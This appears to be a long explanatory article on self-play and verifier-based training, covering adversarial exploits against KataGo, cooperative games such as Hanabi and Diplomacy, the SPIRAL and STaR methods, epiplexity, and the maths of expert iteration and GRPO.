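All four attacks use variants of the ring. People find the variants about equally easy to handle, but the programs have to learn each one almost separately. The defences still made attacks harder. A second attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the nine-round defender, won 81% of games against it at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096 simulations.

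David Wu, KataGo's creator, gives the most convincing explanation in the online discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. To judge whether a group of stones is safe, a player counts its liberties, the empty points next to it. KataGo's network probably counts by passing totals from stone to stone, which works on a branching group but counts the same liberties repeatedly on a ring. Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. A training run of 21 million Go games, like AlphaZero's, would contain up to about 21,000 examples, but the network would gain very little overall from learning a harder way to count just to handle them.

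The transformer's failure weakens the part of this explanation that depends on the type of network, but not the part about the shortage of data. Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely remaining cause. Wu similarly said of their results, in the discussion of *Beyond the board*, that self-play explores ordinary fights fairly well, but rings are too rare in its games, and lessons from ordinary fights don't carry over to them.

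These gaps hardly matter in normal play, and KataGo remained an excellent opponent and teacher. Self-play also finds the easy exploits by itself, because a copy that stumbles on one starts winning with it. But if neither side ever probes a weakness, neither loses games because of it, so ordinary self-play may never remove it, however long it runs. An opponent who goes looking for weaknesses may still find it, even if it rarely comes up in normal play.

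In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. In the deciding game, Shin had five hours and KataGo had 20 seconds a move. Shin won by avoiding fights and securing territory, so the match provides evidence about the margin between KataGo and the best humans, but little about whether the ring weakness remains.

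### Partners and games with many players

Self-play can be more misleading when players have to cooperate. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Two copies of a program can agree during training that a hint about red means "play your newest card", though they could equally have settled on "discard your oldest card". If there are $k$ equally good conventions and each training run settles on one at random, programs from two runs will share a convention only $1/k$ of the time. Self-play programs for Hanabi have scored almost perfectly with their own copies but very badly with programs from other runs. More self-play doesn't help, because the score it maximises is already near its limit.

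Researchers measure cross-play, the score when separately trained programs play together. Exploiters like AlphaStar's, which are trained to beat other programs, can't simply be added to a cooperative game, because the easiest way to lower a shared score is to sabotage it. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) found that in Overcooked, a game about sharing a kitchen, two earlier methods that rewarded programs for being incompatible with one another produced low cross-play scores partly through self-sabotage. The paper's own method, which requires each program to keep playing in its own interest, produced different strategies that still worked together.

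In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then move their armies simultaneously. The two-player guarantee no longer applies, because a strategy in equilibrium with six copies of itself can do badly against players with different expectations, as people often have. Deciding whether to trust an offer of alliance requires knowing how people keep and break promises, which the rules don't cover. Meta therefore trained its program Cicero (2022) on human games to write messages, and Cicero planned its moves using a model of how people play. Over 40 games in an online league, it scored more than twice the human average.

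### Language models that play games

A language model has already learned human conventions, and its developers usually care little about how well it plays board games. They use games to train general reasoning. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu et al., 2025) trained models on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a three-card form of poker), and a simple negotiation game. A single model played both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move. It did no tree search, and the only reward was the result of the game.

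Because both sides share the same parameters, every game rewards the model in one role and penalises it in the other. Some roles are also easier than others: in noughts and crosses, the first player has an advantage. The method therefore keeps a running average $b_{G,p}$ of the results $R_p$ for each game $G$ and role $p$, and trains on the difference:

$$A_{G,p}=R_p-b_{G,p}$$

If the first player averages +0.3, a win in that role counts as +0.7, and a win as second player counts as +1.3. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its general reasoning score fell from 44% to 40%.

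Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training a model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. They averaged the scores over eight tests, mainly of mathematics and science, none of which were used in training.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
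| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Training against random moves didn't help, and training against a fixed language model helped at first and then levelled off. The model trained against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, while the self-play model won 51–52% against its own version from 16 updates earlier. Liu and colleagues interpret the 62.5% as the model exploiting a fixed opponent and the 51–52% as a sign that self-play provided a steady challenge. The win rates alone can't establish either, since a rising win rate may also reflect real learning, and a model that had stopped improving would also win about 50% against its recent self. Self-play did better on the reasoning tests, which are better evidence than the win rates.

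It is less clear what the models learned from the games. An automated analysis found the same habits in games and in mathematics, such as working through cases one by one, which appeared in 72% of late game records and 71% of mathematics solutions. But Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4, almost as high as all three games together did, so the mix of games probably mattered little. The large gains were in base models, while the two models already trained to follow instructions or to reason gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. Against Gemini-2.0-Flash, the self-play model won 59.5% of games on average, but an ordinary instruction-tuned model won 57.6% without this training.

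As in the experiments by Molfetta and colleagues, much of the gain may therefore have come from general practice at following instructions and giving a usable answer. But the lead over imitation suggests that playing against an equal opponent also helped.

Liu and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, later wrote in *SPADE* that self-play with large language models is often unstable and can collapse when the model's own abilities limit the solutions it can reach. A model can also learn only so much from a fixed game. Noughts and crosses, for example, is a draw with correct play, so once both copies have learned to play correctly, the result is no longer uncertain even though they are equally matched.

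## Where the new information comes from

A player soon learns everything there is to learn from noughts and crosses, but AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, and the AlphaZero algorithm is also short. By the end of training, the network's weights held megabytes of knowledge about openings, tactics and the value of pieces, although the program had seen no human games. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two standard theories of information imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

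### Two results that seem to rule it out

In Claude Shannon's theory, the entropy $H(X)$ of a random quantity $X$ is the average number of bits it takes to record its value. The mutual information $I(X;W)$ is the number of bits that knowing $X$ saves when recording $W$. Suppose $W$ is some part of the world, $X$ is data collected about it, and $Y$ is anything a computer produces from $X$ without observing $W$ again. The data processing inequality states that

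$$I(Y;W)\le I(X;W)$$

Processing data can preserve or lose information about the world, but it can't add any. A related result is that $H(f(X))\le H(X)$ for any fixed calculation $f$, where $H$ is entropy. For example, two fair coin tosses have an entropy of 2 bits, but the number of heads has only 1.5 because heads-tails and tails-heads give the same count.

Shannon's theory deals with random quantities, and the rules of chess aren't random. Kolmogorov complexity extends the idea to fixed objects. $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$, and for any calculation $f$,

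$$K(f(x))\le K(x)+K(f)+c$$

where $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $x$. The reason is simple: one way to produce $f(x)$ is to produce $x$ and then run $f$ on it. Let $x$ be the rules of chess and $f$ be AlphaZero's training program, including the seed for its random numbers. Then $f(x)$ is the trained network. If the rules and the program take up 100 kilobytes, the network contains at most about 100 kilobytes of information by this measure, however large it is and however well it plays.

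### Limited computing power

Finzi and colleagues trace the puzzle to an assumption both theories share, that computing power is unlimited. Kolmogorov complexity counts a program's length but not its running time. Someone with unlimited computing power could work out perfect chess from the rules and would have no use for AlphaZero's weights. For everyone else, having the rules is very different from having the result of thousands of hours of computing. Similarly, the product of two large primes fully determines them, so the primes add no information in Shannon's sense, but finding them can be far beyond any existing computer.

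Limited computing power also makes some orderly things look random. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed of $k$ bits into a longer string of $n$ bits that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer restricted to fast programs, the string has nearly $n$ bits of entropy instead of $k$. A fixed calculation therefore creates information for that observer, but none of it is worth learning.

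To separate structure from randomness, they use a two-part code. The first part is a program $P$ that assigns a probability to every possible dataset. The second part records the actual data $X$ with the help of those probabilities, which takes $\log_2 1/P(X)$ bits. Only programs that run within a time limit $T$ qualify, and the best one makes the expected total as short as possible:

$$P^*=\arg\min_{P\in\mathcal P_T}\Big\{|P|+\mathbb E\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big]\Big\}$$

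Epiplexity is the length of the winning program, $S_T(X)=|P^*|$, and measures the structure that the observer can extract. Time-bounded entropy is the expected length of the second part, $H_T(X)=\mathbb E[\log_2 1/P^*(X)]$, and measures what still looks random.

Suppose a dataset is a million bits long and there are four candidate programs:

| Program | Length in bits | Bits to record the data | Total |
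|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every bit as a coin toss | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| Uses the main regularities | 50,000 | 600,000 | 650,000 |
| Uses many minor regularities too | 400,000 | 500,000 | 900,000 |
| Reruns the process that made the data | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

If the last program is too slow to qualify, the one with the main regularities is chosen, giving an epiplexity of 50,000 bits and a time-bounded entropy of 600,000. Without a time limit, the last program is chosen and the dataset seems to contain only 2,000 bits. Kolmogorov complexity, which has no time limit, gives a similarly low figure for AlphaZero.

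### Estimating epiplexity

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks on the data. The simplest estimate uses the training loss, which is the number of bits the network needs to record each new piece of data before training on it. If $P_i$ is the network after $i$ steps, $Z_i$ is the next piece of data and $P_M$ is the final network, then

$$|P|\approx\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\Big(\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)}-\log_2\frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\Big)$$

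On a graph of the loss, this is the area between the curve and its final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from 5 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens and then stays flat, the area is a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. The area is large only if the loss falls substantially over many tokens. Random data give almost no area because the loss never falls, and a simple pattern gives little because the loss falls at once.

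The loss-curve estimate isn't rigorous, because it subtracts one upper limit from another, and the result isn't necessarily a limit itself. A stricter method, in which one network learns from samples produced by another, takes two to ten times as long. The loss-curve estimates were typically several times higher than the stricter ones, but both methods mostly ranked datasets in a similar order. The loss curve is therefore better for comparing datasets than for measuring how many bits a network has learned.

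### Three cellular automata

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each either 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its current value and the values of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are $2^8=256$ rules. Finzi and colleagues generated random rows of 64 cells, ran a rule for 48 steps, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Each dataset had 100 million tokens.

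Rule 15 sets each cell to the opposite of its left neighbour. After 48 steps the reversals cancel, and the row has shifted 48 places, apart from possible effects at the edges. The models learned this almost immediately, so both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. Under rule 30, the final row looked like noise to the models and the loss didn't improve, which meant maximum time-bounded entropy and no epiplexity. Rule 54 produces complicated but partly predictable patterns. The loss fell slowly and kept falling with more computing, which gave high epiplexity and moderate randomness.

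The three programs are almost identical and use the same amount of computation, so computing time alone doesn't determine how much there is to learn from their output. Finzi and colleagues suggest generating data with processes that are hard to reverse, which excludes rule 15. But rule 30 is also thought to be hard to reverse, so this advice isn't enough on its own. For self-play, the result suggests that the choice of game or task matters as much as the number of games.

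Even the order of the data can matter. Finzi and colleagues trained models on human chess games with the final position placed either before or after the moves. Working out the moves from the final position takes a better grasp of the game than working out the position from the moves, which is routine. The data were harder to predict and had higher epiplexity when the position came first, although both versions contain the same information under Shannon's theory. The difference appeared only with enough compute; models from small training runs seem to have learned the same surface patterns from both versions.

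High epiplexity doesn't guarantee that data are useful for any particular task. A network could learn a lot about rule 54 and still play chess badly. But there is some evidence of a link. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write programs whose output another model learned to predict. The output of later versions had higher epiplexity, and small models trained on it also predicted real text, audio and images better.

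### What a verdict adds

A mathematics problem with one correct answer raises the same puzzle as chess. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, express this as $H(Y\mid X)=0$, meaning that the answer $Y$ contains no further Shannon information once the question $X$ is given. But a model that can't reliably work out the answer still learns something when a verifier marks its attempt right or wrong.

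Suppose the model's solve rate on a problem is $p$. A pass then provides $\log_2(1/p)$ bits and a failure provides $\log_2(1/(1-p))$, so the rarer outcome is more informative. The average, weighted by how often each outcome happens, is $H(p)$, the same as for the result of a game. At a solve rate of 0.5, each attempt provides one bit. At 0.01, a pass provides 6.6 bits but happens only once in a hundred attempts, while each failure provides about 0.014, so the average is about 0.08. At 0 or 1, the result is certain in advance and provides no information.

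Expert iteration often keeps the correct answers and discards the rest. If the model gives answer $y$ a probability $a(y)$, then filtering removes the wrong answers and divides the probability of each correct one by $p$, so that they again add up to 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old distribution to the new one is

$$\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\frac{a(y)}{p}\log_2\frac{a(y)/p}{a(y)}=\log_2\frac1p$$

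Filtering out incorrect answers moves the model's distribution by 1 bit when half the answers are correct and by 6.6 bits when one in a hundred is. Dymetman (2026) proves in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that this is the smallest change that leaves only correct answers. Filtering also preserves the relative likelihoods of the correct answers, so one that was ten times as likely as another remains so. If the model never produces a correct answer, filtering leaves no answers at all.

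Rare successes therefore make the largest corrections but take many attempts to find. At a solve rate of 1%, a model needs 100 attempts on average to get one correct answer. The verdicts on those attempts provide about 8 bits in total, and training on the correct answer moves the model by 6.6 bits.

The same kind of count gives a rough estimate for AlphaZero. A chess game has three possible results, so each game provides at most $\log_2 3\approx1.6$ bits, and 44 million games provide at most about 70 million bits, or 9 megabytes. The searches probably supplied much more. In the earlier worked example, searching from a single position gave a correction of about half a bit, and every game has dozens of positions. The results and corrections could therefore account for megabytes of knowledge if the learner couldn't have predicted them for itself.

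### Verdicts compared with text

Text provides much more information per token than reinforcement learning does. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that each token of text gives a model up to 16 bits at the start of training and about 3 bits for most of it. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 12,000 tokens of reasoning on a competition problem and receive at most one bit. The same amount of text would provide about 36,000 bits. For software tasks that take a million tokens, the ratio is in the millions.

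These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and some of the information in text is of little use. The exact wording of a hasty online comment takes many bits to record and teaches a model almost nothing. A grade can also carry more information than a pass or fail. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) puts the limit at 3.3 bits for a score from 1 to 10 and about 17,600 bits for 1,024 tokens of written feedback. The second figure assumes that every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. At 3 bits per token, the same feedback would contain about 3,000 bits, and some of those would only record the choice of wording.

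Reinforcement learning often produces large gains within a few hundred updates, which is hard to explain given how little information it receives. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a speculative blog post from July, accepts the low bit count but argues that those bits are all about success at the task. Predicting text also trains a model on word choice, style and much else that doesn't affect whether an answer is correct. According to the post, this is why training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation provides a signal at every token.

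*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) provides some evidence for this view. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues froze a model with about 7.6 billion parameters and trained only 13 added parameters, which take up 26 bytes. On school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while training on worked solutions reached only 83%. The size of the gain is uncertain, because another table in the paper lists the model's accuracy on the same test as 88.2% before this training. Across six mathematics tests, training the 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training every parameter raised it to 55.2%.

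A mathematics course can't fit into 26 bytes, so the model must already have had most of the ability, and training changed how it used that ability. The blog post likewise concludes that reinforcement learning in general works when the model needs only a small change, and would be a hopeless way to learn a language from scratch. AlphaZero did start from scratch, but it learned from search targets as well as game results, and it needed tens of millions of games.

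Some of the improvement may not come from the verdicts. Mao and colleagues trained versions of the language model OLMo-2 with rewards assigned as if by coin toss. Such a reward $R$ contains no information about whether an answer is correct, $C$, so $I(R;C)=0$ for any given question and training history. One version, saved early in a later training stage that used selected, higher-quality data, still improved at synthetic arithmetic from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 percentage points. Four of the eight runs produced nearly all of that gain.

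The effect was unstable. Across twelve versions from that stage, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8. In an earlier version, random rewards added only 4.3 points while correct ones added 79.5, so correct rewards can matter a great deal. But a higher score after reinforcement learning isn't enough to show that the model learned anything from the verifier.

### Facts that have to be observed

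A program can find good Go moves by computing because they follow from the rules. Contingent information, such as the melting point of tin (232 °C) or yesterday's news, depends on how a particular world happens to be. Somebody has to observe it, because playing Go won't reveal it.

Here the data processing inequality gives the right answer. If $W$ is the melting point of tin and $X$ is the rules of Go, then $I(X;W)=0$, and nothing computed from the rules can provide information about the melting point. A simulation of tin atoms could estimate it, but only because physicists had already measured the constants the simulation uses. Computation can also derive facts that are only implicit in a corpus, for example by combining two documents, but it can't supply a fact if the corpus contains no evidence about it.

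A verifier that observes the world can supply facts that computation alone can't. Suppose the melting point of a metal lies somewhere between 0 and 1,024 °C. Heating a sample to 512 °C and checking whether it has melted rules out half the range, and ten such tests narrow it down to about one degree. Each test provides one bit, as does a verdict on a mathematics problem that the model solves half the time. A fast enough computer could have worked out the mathematics verdict in advance, but it would have needed other measurements to predict the test result.

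Cowsik and colleagues build this distinction into a formula for how well a model predicts data. A standard formula gives the loss $L$ as a function of the number of parameters $N$ and the amount of data $D$:

$$L=E+A\,N^{-\alpha}+B\,D^{-\beta}$$

$E$ is the part of the loss that never goes away, and the other letters are constants. Cowsik and colleagues split the data term in two:

$$L=E+A\,N^{-\alpha}+B\,D_c^{-\beta}+C\,D_u^{-\gamma}$$

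$D_c$ is the effective amount of contingent information, and $D_u$ is the effective amount of universal structure, meaning patterns such as copying and nesting that recur in many kinds of data. More real text increases both, while self-play increases only $D_u$. With self-play, the loss can therefore keep falling, but the missing facts make it level off at a higher floor than it would with more real text.

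In the researchers' experiments, more self-play reduced the loss on real data at a rate comparable to training on real data, except on DNA. They cautiously suggest that much of the benefit of more text may come from universal structure. The formula is an interpretation of the overall curves, since the experiments didn't measure the two amounts separately. The models also had fewer than 25 million parameters, and missing facts could matter more in larger models, which answer questions about the world.

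The split also helps distinguish kinds of synthetic data. Abstract puzzles and program outputs increase $D_u$. Rewriting a small set of documents in many ways helps a model learn the facts they contain. This has a similar effect to increasing $D_c$, but the facts still come from the original documents.

### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems should get most of their data by acting and observing the results. They argue that human data can't contain discoveries people haven't made yet, and that any fixed method of generating synthetic data will stop being useful as the learner improves. Experience stays useful because a stronger system gets into new situations. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working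 with a proof checker.

Silver and Sutton extend the argument to rewards. If an expert judges a plan before anyone has tried it, the system can't learn a strategy whose value the expert doesn't recognize. They prefer grounded rewards, which are based on measurements of what happens after the system acts. A health assistant could learn from a user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a system that designs materials could learn from measured strength. Users would still set the goal, and their feedback would adjust how the system combines the measurements.

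Silver and Sutton use the history of physics to illustrate why they think reasoning alone isn't enough. A system trained on human thought from 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in religious terms, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by running experiments. Without data from the real world, Silver and Sutton write, a system becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

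This argument is strong for physics and weaker for mathematics. A computer program checked AlphaProof's 100 million proofs, so they added computable structure but no observations of the physical world. That was enough for AlphaProof to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The essay's term "experience" covers both these proofs and the health assistant's measurements, but only the measurements could correct a false belief about the world.

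Sutton took a harder line in an August 2026 podcast. According to the episode summary on Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton and Javed, his co-founder at a new AI company, think synthetic data is "a big mistake" because of what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any system or simulator that every approximation needs constant updating. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data …* (2026) quotes Sutton as saying that any simulation of the world is "microscopic" by comparison, and that there can be no synthetic data "for other people's minds". Sutton also objects that somebody has to decide what data to generate, which makes the system depend on human judgement again.

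The Next Web notes that the objection is weakest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. It doesn't apply to Go, because the rules fully define the game and a simulator can reproduce them exactly. It is much stronger for negotiation or medicine. Two copies of a model can bargain with each other a million times, but they can learn nothing about people beyond what their training data already contained, which is why Meta needed human games to train Cicero for Diplomacy.

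The point about human judgement is harder to rebut. Cowsik and colleagues let a model choose which programs to write, but they picked its reward after trying several alternatives in small experiments and tuned their settings partly on real text and DNA.

Learning from the world can be much slower than self-play, a practical problem that Silver and Sutton say little about. AlphaZero played its 44 million chess games in nine hours. A health assistant might have to wait weeks to find out whether its advice lowered someone's resting heart rate, and by then the person may also have changed jobs, caught a cold or started sleeping better, which would make the effect of the advice harder to isolate.

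## How language models learn from their own checked answers

Tree search requires scoring half-finished reasoning, and DeepSeek had trouble training a model to do this. Checking a finished answer is much easier when a mathematics problem has a known result or a programming task comes with tests. A language model can therefore do expert iteration without tree search, by sampling answers and training on the ones that pass the check.

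### Sampling and filtering

The method needs a model, a set of problems and a verifier. Each round has four steps:

1. The current model writes $n$ answers to every problem, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The program keeps the correct answers, often only up to a fixed number per problem.
4. Training teaches a model to predict the kept answers token by token, and this model writes the answers in the next round.

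Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, call their version ReST<sup>EM</sup>. The last two letters stand for expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that improves a model by alternating between two steps. Let $s_\theta(x)$ be the model's solve rate on problem $x$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ the probability it gives to answer $y$. For any distribution $q$ that covers only correct answers,

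$$\log s_\theta(x)\ \ge\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}q(y)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{q(y)}$$

The expectation step holds $\theta$ fixed and chooses the $q$ that makes the two sides equal, $q(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/s_\theta(x)$. This is the model's own distribution with the wrong answers removed, so sampling answers from the model and filtering out the wrong ones gives samples from $q$. The maximisation step holds $q$ fixed and adjusts $\theta$ to raise the right-hand side, which means training the model to imitate the filtered answers. Neither step can lower the right-hand side, so the average of $\log s_\theta$ over the training problems can't fall from one round to the next.

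That guarantee holds only if both steps are exact, but a real run draws a limited number of answers and trains imperfectly on them. The guarantee also doesn't cover problems outside the training set.

### Formal proofs

An early use of this loop with language models still used some search. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A proof in Lean is a series of commands called tactics. The number of possible tactics is unlimited, and theorem proving has no opponent who improves along with the learner. Polu and colleagues argued that the main role of self-play is to supply tasks of rising difficulty, and that a collection of theorems can do the same if their difficulty varies enough.

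The model had 774 million parameters and had already been trained on web text and human proofs. In each round it attempted about 25,000 theorems from Lean's main library, using a search that tried eight tactics at each of up to 512 points. Successful proofs were added to the training data for the next model, which was trained from the same starting point. Unproved goals served as negative examples for the part of the model that guided the search.

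After eight rounds of retraining, the model proved 62.6% of held-out theorems in one attempt, up from 56.3%. Its proofs of the training theorems were also shorter, averaging 4.0 steps instead of 4.8. By then the model had generated more than 90% of its own training data.

More attempts can find more proofs even without retraining, so Polu and colleagues compared expert iteration with repeated search using the original model. Expert iteration did much better for the same computing power. They also generated 5,600 inequalities by combining well-known ones to different depths. The retrained models proved 6 of the 800 deepest, while repeated search with the original model proved none. The number is small, but it is evidence that training on easier proofs can help models prove harder ones.

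Progress on competition problems was slower. Polu and colleagues translated 327 textbook and competition exercises into Lean by hand and added them to the training problems. With 64 attempts per problem, the final model solved 36.6% of a separate test set, up from 33.6% before expert iteration. The model could rarely chain more than two or three difficult steps.

### Working back from a known answer

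Most reasoning problems have no Lean version, but many have a known final answer. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used such answers in *STaR* to teach GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to reason in ordinary language. They showed it about ten worked examples, had it write its reasoning and one answer for each training question, and kept the reasoning that led to correct answers. In each round, they went back to the original model and trained it on the latest collection, to limit overfitting.

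The loop stalls when the model stops solving new problems, because failures add nothing to the training data. To address this, STaR gives the model the correct answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it. If the model succeeds, the program deletes the hint and stores the reasoning as if the model had found it without help. Zelikman and colleagues call this rationalization. It helps because justifying a known answer is often easier than finding the answer.

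On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples alone and 60.0% after training to give answers without reasoning. With STaR, it scored 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them, close to the 73.0% of a model 30 times larger. The hints made little difference on school mathematics, where they added only 0.5% of the training problems and raised the score from 10.1% to 10.7%.

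*Lean-STaR* (2024) applied the same idea to formal proofs. Its model first learned from explanations written afterward for the steps of human proofs, then trained on its own verified proofs. The pass rate on the competition test set that Polu and colleagues used rose from 30.3% to 36.1%.

STaR only works if the model can already solve some of the problems. It failed with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on arithmetic. Lucky guesses can also add bad reasoning to the training data, since a random choice among five options is right 20% of the time. Singh and colleagues found in early experiments that hints made this problem considerably worse, and they left hints out of ReST<sup>EM</sup>.

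### Smaller gains after the first round

ReST<sup>EM</sup> sampled 32 answers for each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 64 for each of 2,342 programming problems, whereas STaR sampled one per problem. Singh and colleagues used it to train versions of PaLM 2, Google's main language model at the time. The largest version gained 6.34 percentage points in mathematics and 6.4 in programming, more than the smaller versions did.

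A model can keep writing new answers to the same problems, but they become less useful. Most of the improvement came in the first round. The mathematics score was 41.0% after the second round and 41.9% after the third, while a second round of training on programming lowered the test score. Performance on the training problems kept rising, so Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting to a small set of problems. The effect was stronger in programming, which had about a third as many problems as mathematics.

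Repeating the loop still worked better than sampling more solutions in a single round. Training once on three times as many solutions gave 40.3% in mathematics, below the result after two rounds. These differences are small, and Singh and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the runs and measure the noise.

Singh and colleagues trained one version of a model on human-written solutions and another on the model's own, using about 5,000 problems with one correct solution each. The version trained on the model's own solutions scored higher. They suggest that a model learns more easily from text close to what it would write itself.

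### How easy problems fill the dataset

If a model has solve rate $p$ on a problem, the chance of at least one success in $n$ samples is $1-(1-p)^n$. With 8 samples, this is 57% for a solve rate of 0.1 and 8% for 0.01. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 problems at each of three solve rates:

| Solve rate | Chance of at least one success | Expected correct answers | Share of the dataset | Share with one answer kept per problem |
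|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | nearly 100% | 7,200 | 89% | 61% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 800 | 10% | 35% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 80 | 1% | 5% |

Without rebalancing, nearly nine-tenths of the training data comes from problems the model can already solve. The hardest third of problems supplies 1%, although the model's rare successes on them correct its policy the most.

Expectation-maximisation doesn't require this imbalance. In the exact expectation step, the probabilities in $q$ add up to 1 for every problem, so each solvable problem has equal weight. The imbalance comes from pooling all the correct samples, which weights each problem by its solve rate. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) makes a similar criticism of drawing the same number of samples for every problem.

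Singh and colleagues limited the imbalance by keeping at most ten solutions per problem. *EmbodiedMind* (2026), which describes training for models that control robots, keeps the problems that the model solves only sometimes, adds a limited share of those it always solves, and drops those it never solves. But a cap or a filter can't add correct solutions where the model found none. A problem with a solve rate of 0.01 needs about 84 samples, instead of 8, for the same 57% chance of at least one success.

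### Filtering as reinforcement learning

Training only on successes is also a simple form of reinforcement learning. Suppose the aim is to maximise the expected reward $r$. The standard formula for the direction of improvement, known as the policy gradient, is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y)]=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

When a model $\pi$ samples an answer $y$ and receives reward $r(y)$, the gradient of its expected reward is $\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)]$, which follows from the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. If $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the wrong answers contribute nothing to the right-hand side, which leaves the update for ordinary training on the correct answers. Zelikman and colleagues pointed out this connection for STaR.

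The match is exact only for the first update of a round. After that, the model is training on answers from an earlier version of itself. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually generates new answers after every few updates, so the data stay close to what the current model would generate. It can also give wrong answers a negative weight.

A common way of setting these weights is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to one problem, and the weight of answer $i$, called its advantage, is

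$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If one of eight answers is correct, it gets a weight of about +2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If seven are correct, each gets +0.38 and the single wrong one gets −2.65. When all eight are correct or all are wrong, there is nothing to compare and the problem drops out. GRPO therefore does some rebalancing automatically, since a rare success counts seven times as much as a routine one.

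The full method then maximises

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The clip removes the incentive to change this ratio further once it has moved far enough in the favoured direction. The last term penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

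### What wrong answers add

Subtracting a fixed baseline from every reward makes the estimate of the policy gradient less noisy without changing its expected value. With unlimited samples and tiny updates, rewarding only correct answers would therefore push the policy in the same direction as penalising only wrong ones. The two methods behave differently in real runs, which use a few samples and larger steps. Rewarding a correct answer raises the probability of that particular answer, while penalising a wrong one spreads its probability over the alternatives, including correct answers the model hasn't sampled.

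*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that training on correct answers alone quickly reduced the variety of the model's outputs and shortened its reasoning, while training on wrong answers alone preserved variety and lengthened the reasoning. Either kind alone damaged the model's reasoning, and the damage grew with more training. However, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that training on wrong answers alone often matched or beat GRPO.

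Negative examples can also make training unstable. The logarithm of a probability has a maximum of zero but no minimum, so training can keep lowering a wrong answer's log-probability without limit. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that STaR and ReST<sup>EM</sup> are stable because they leave out wrong answers.

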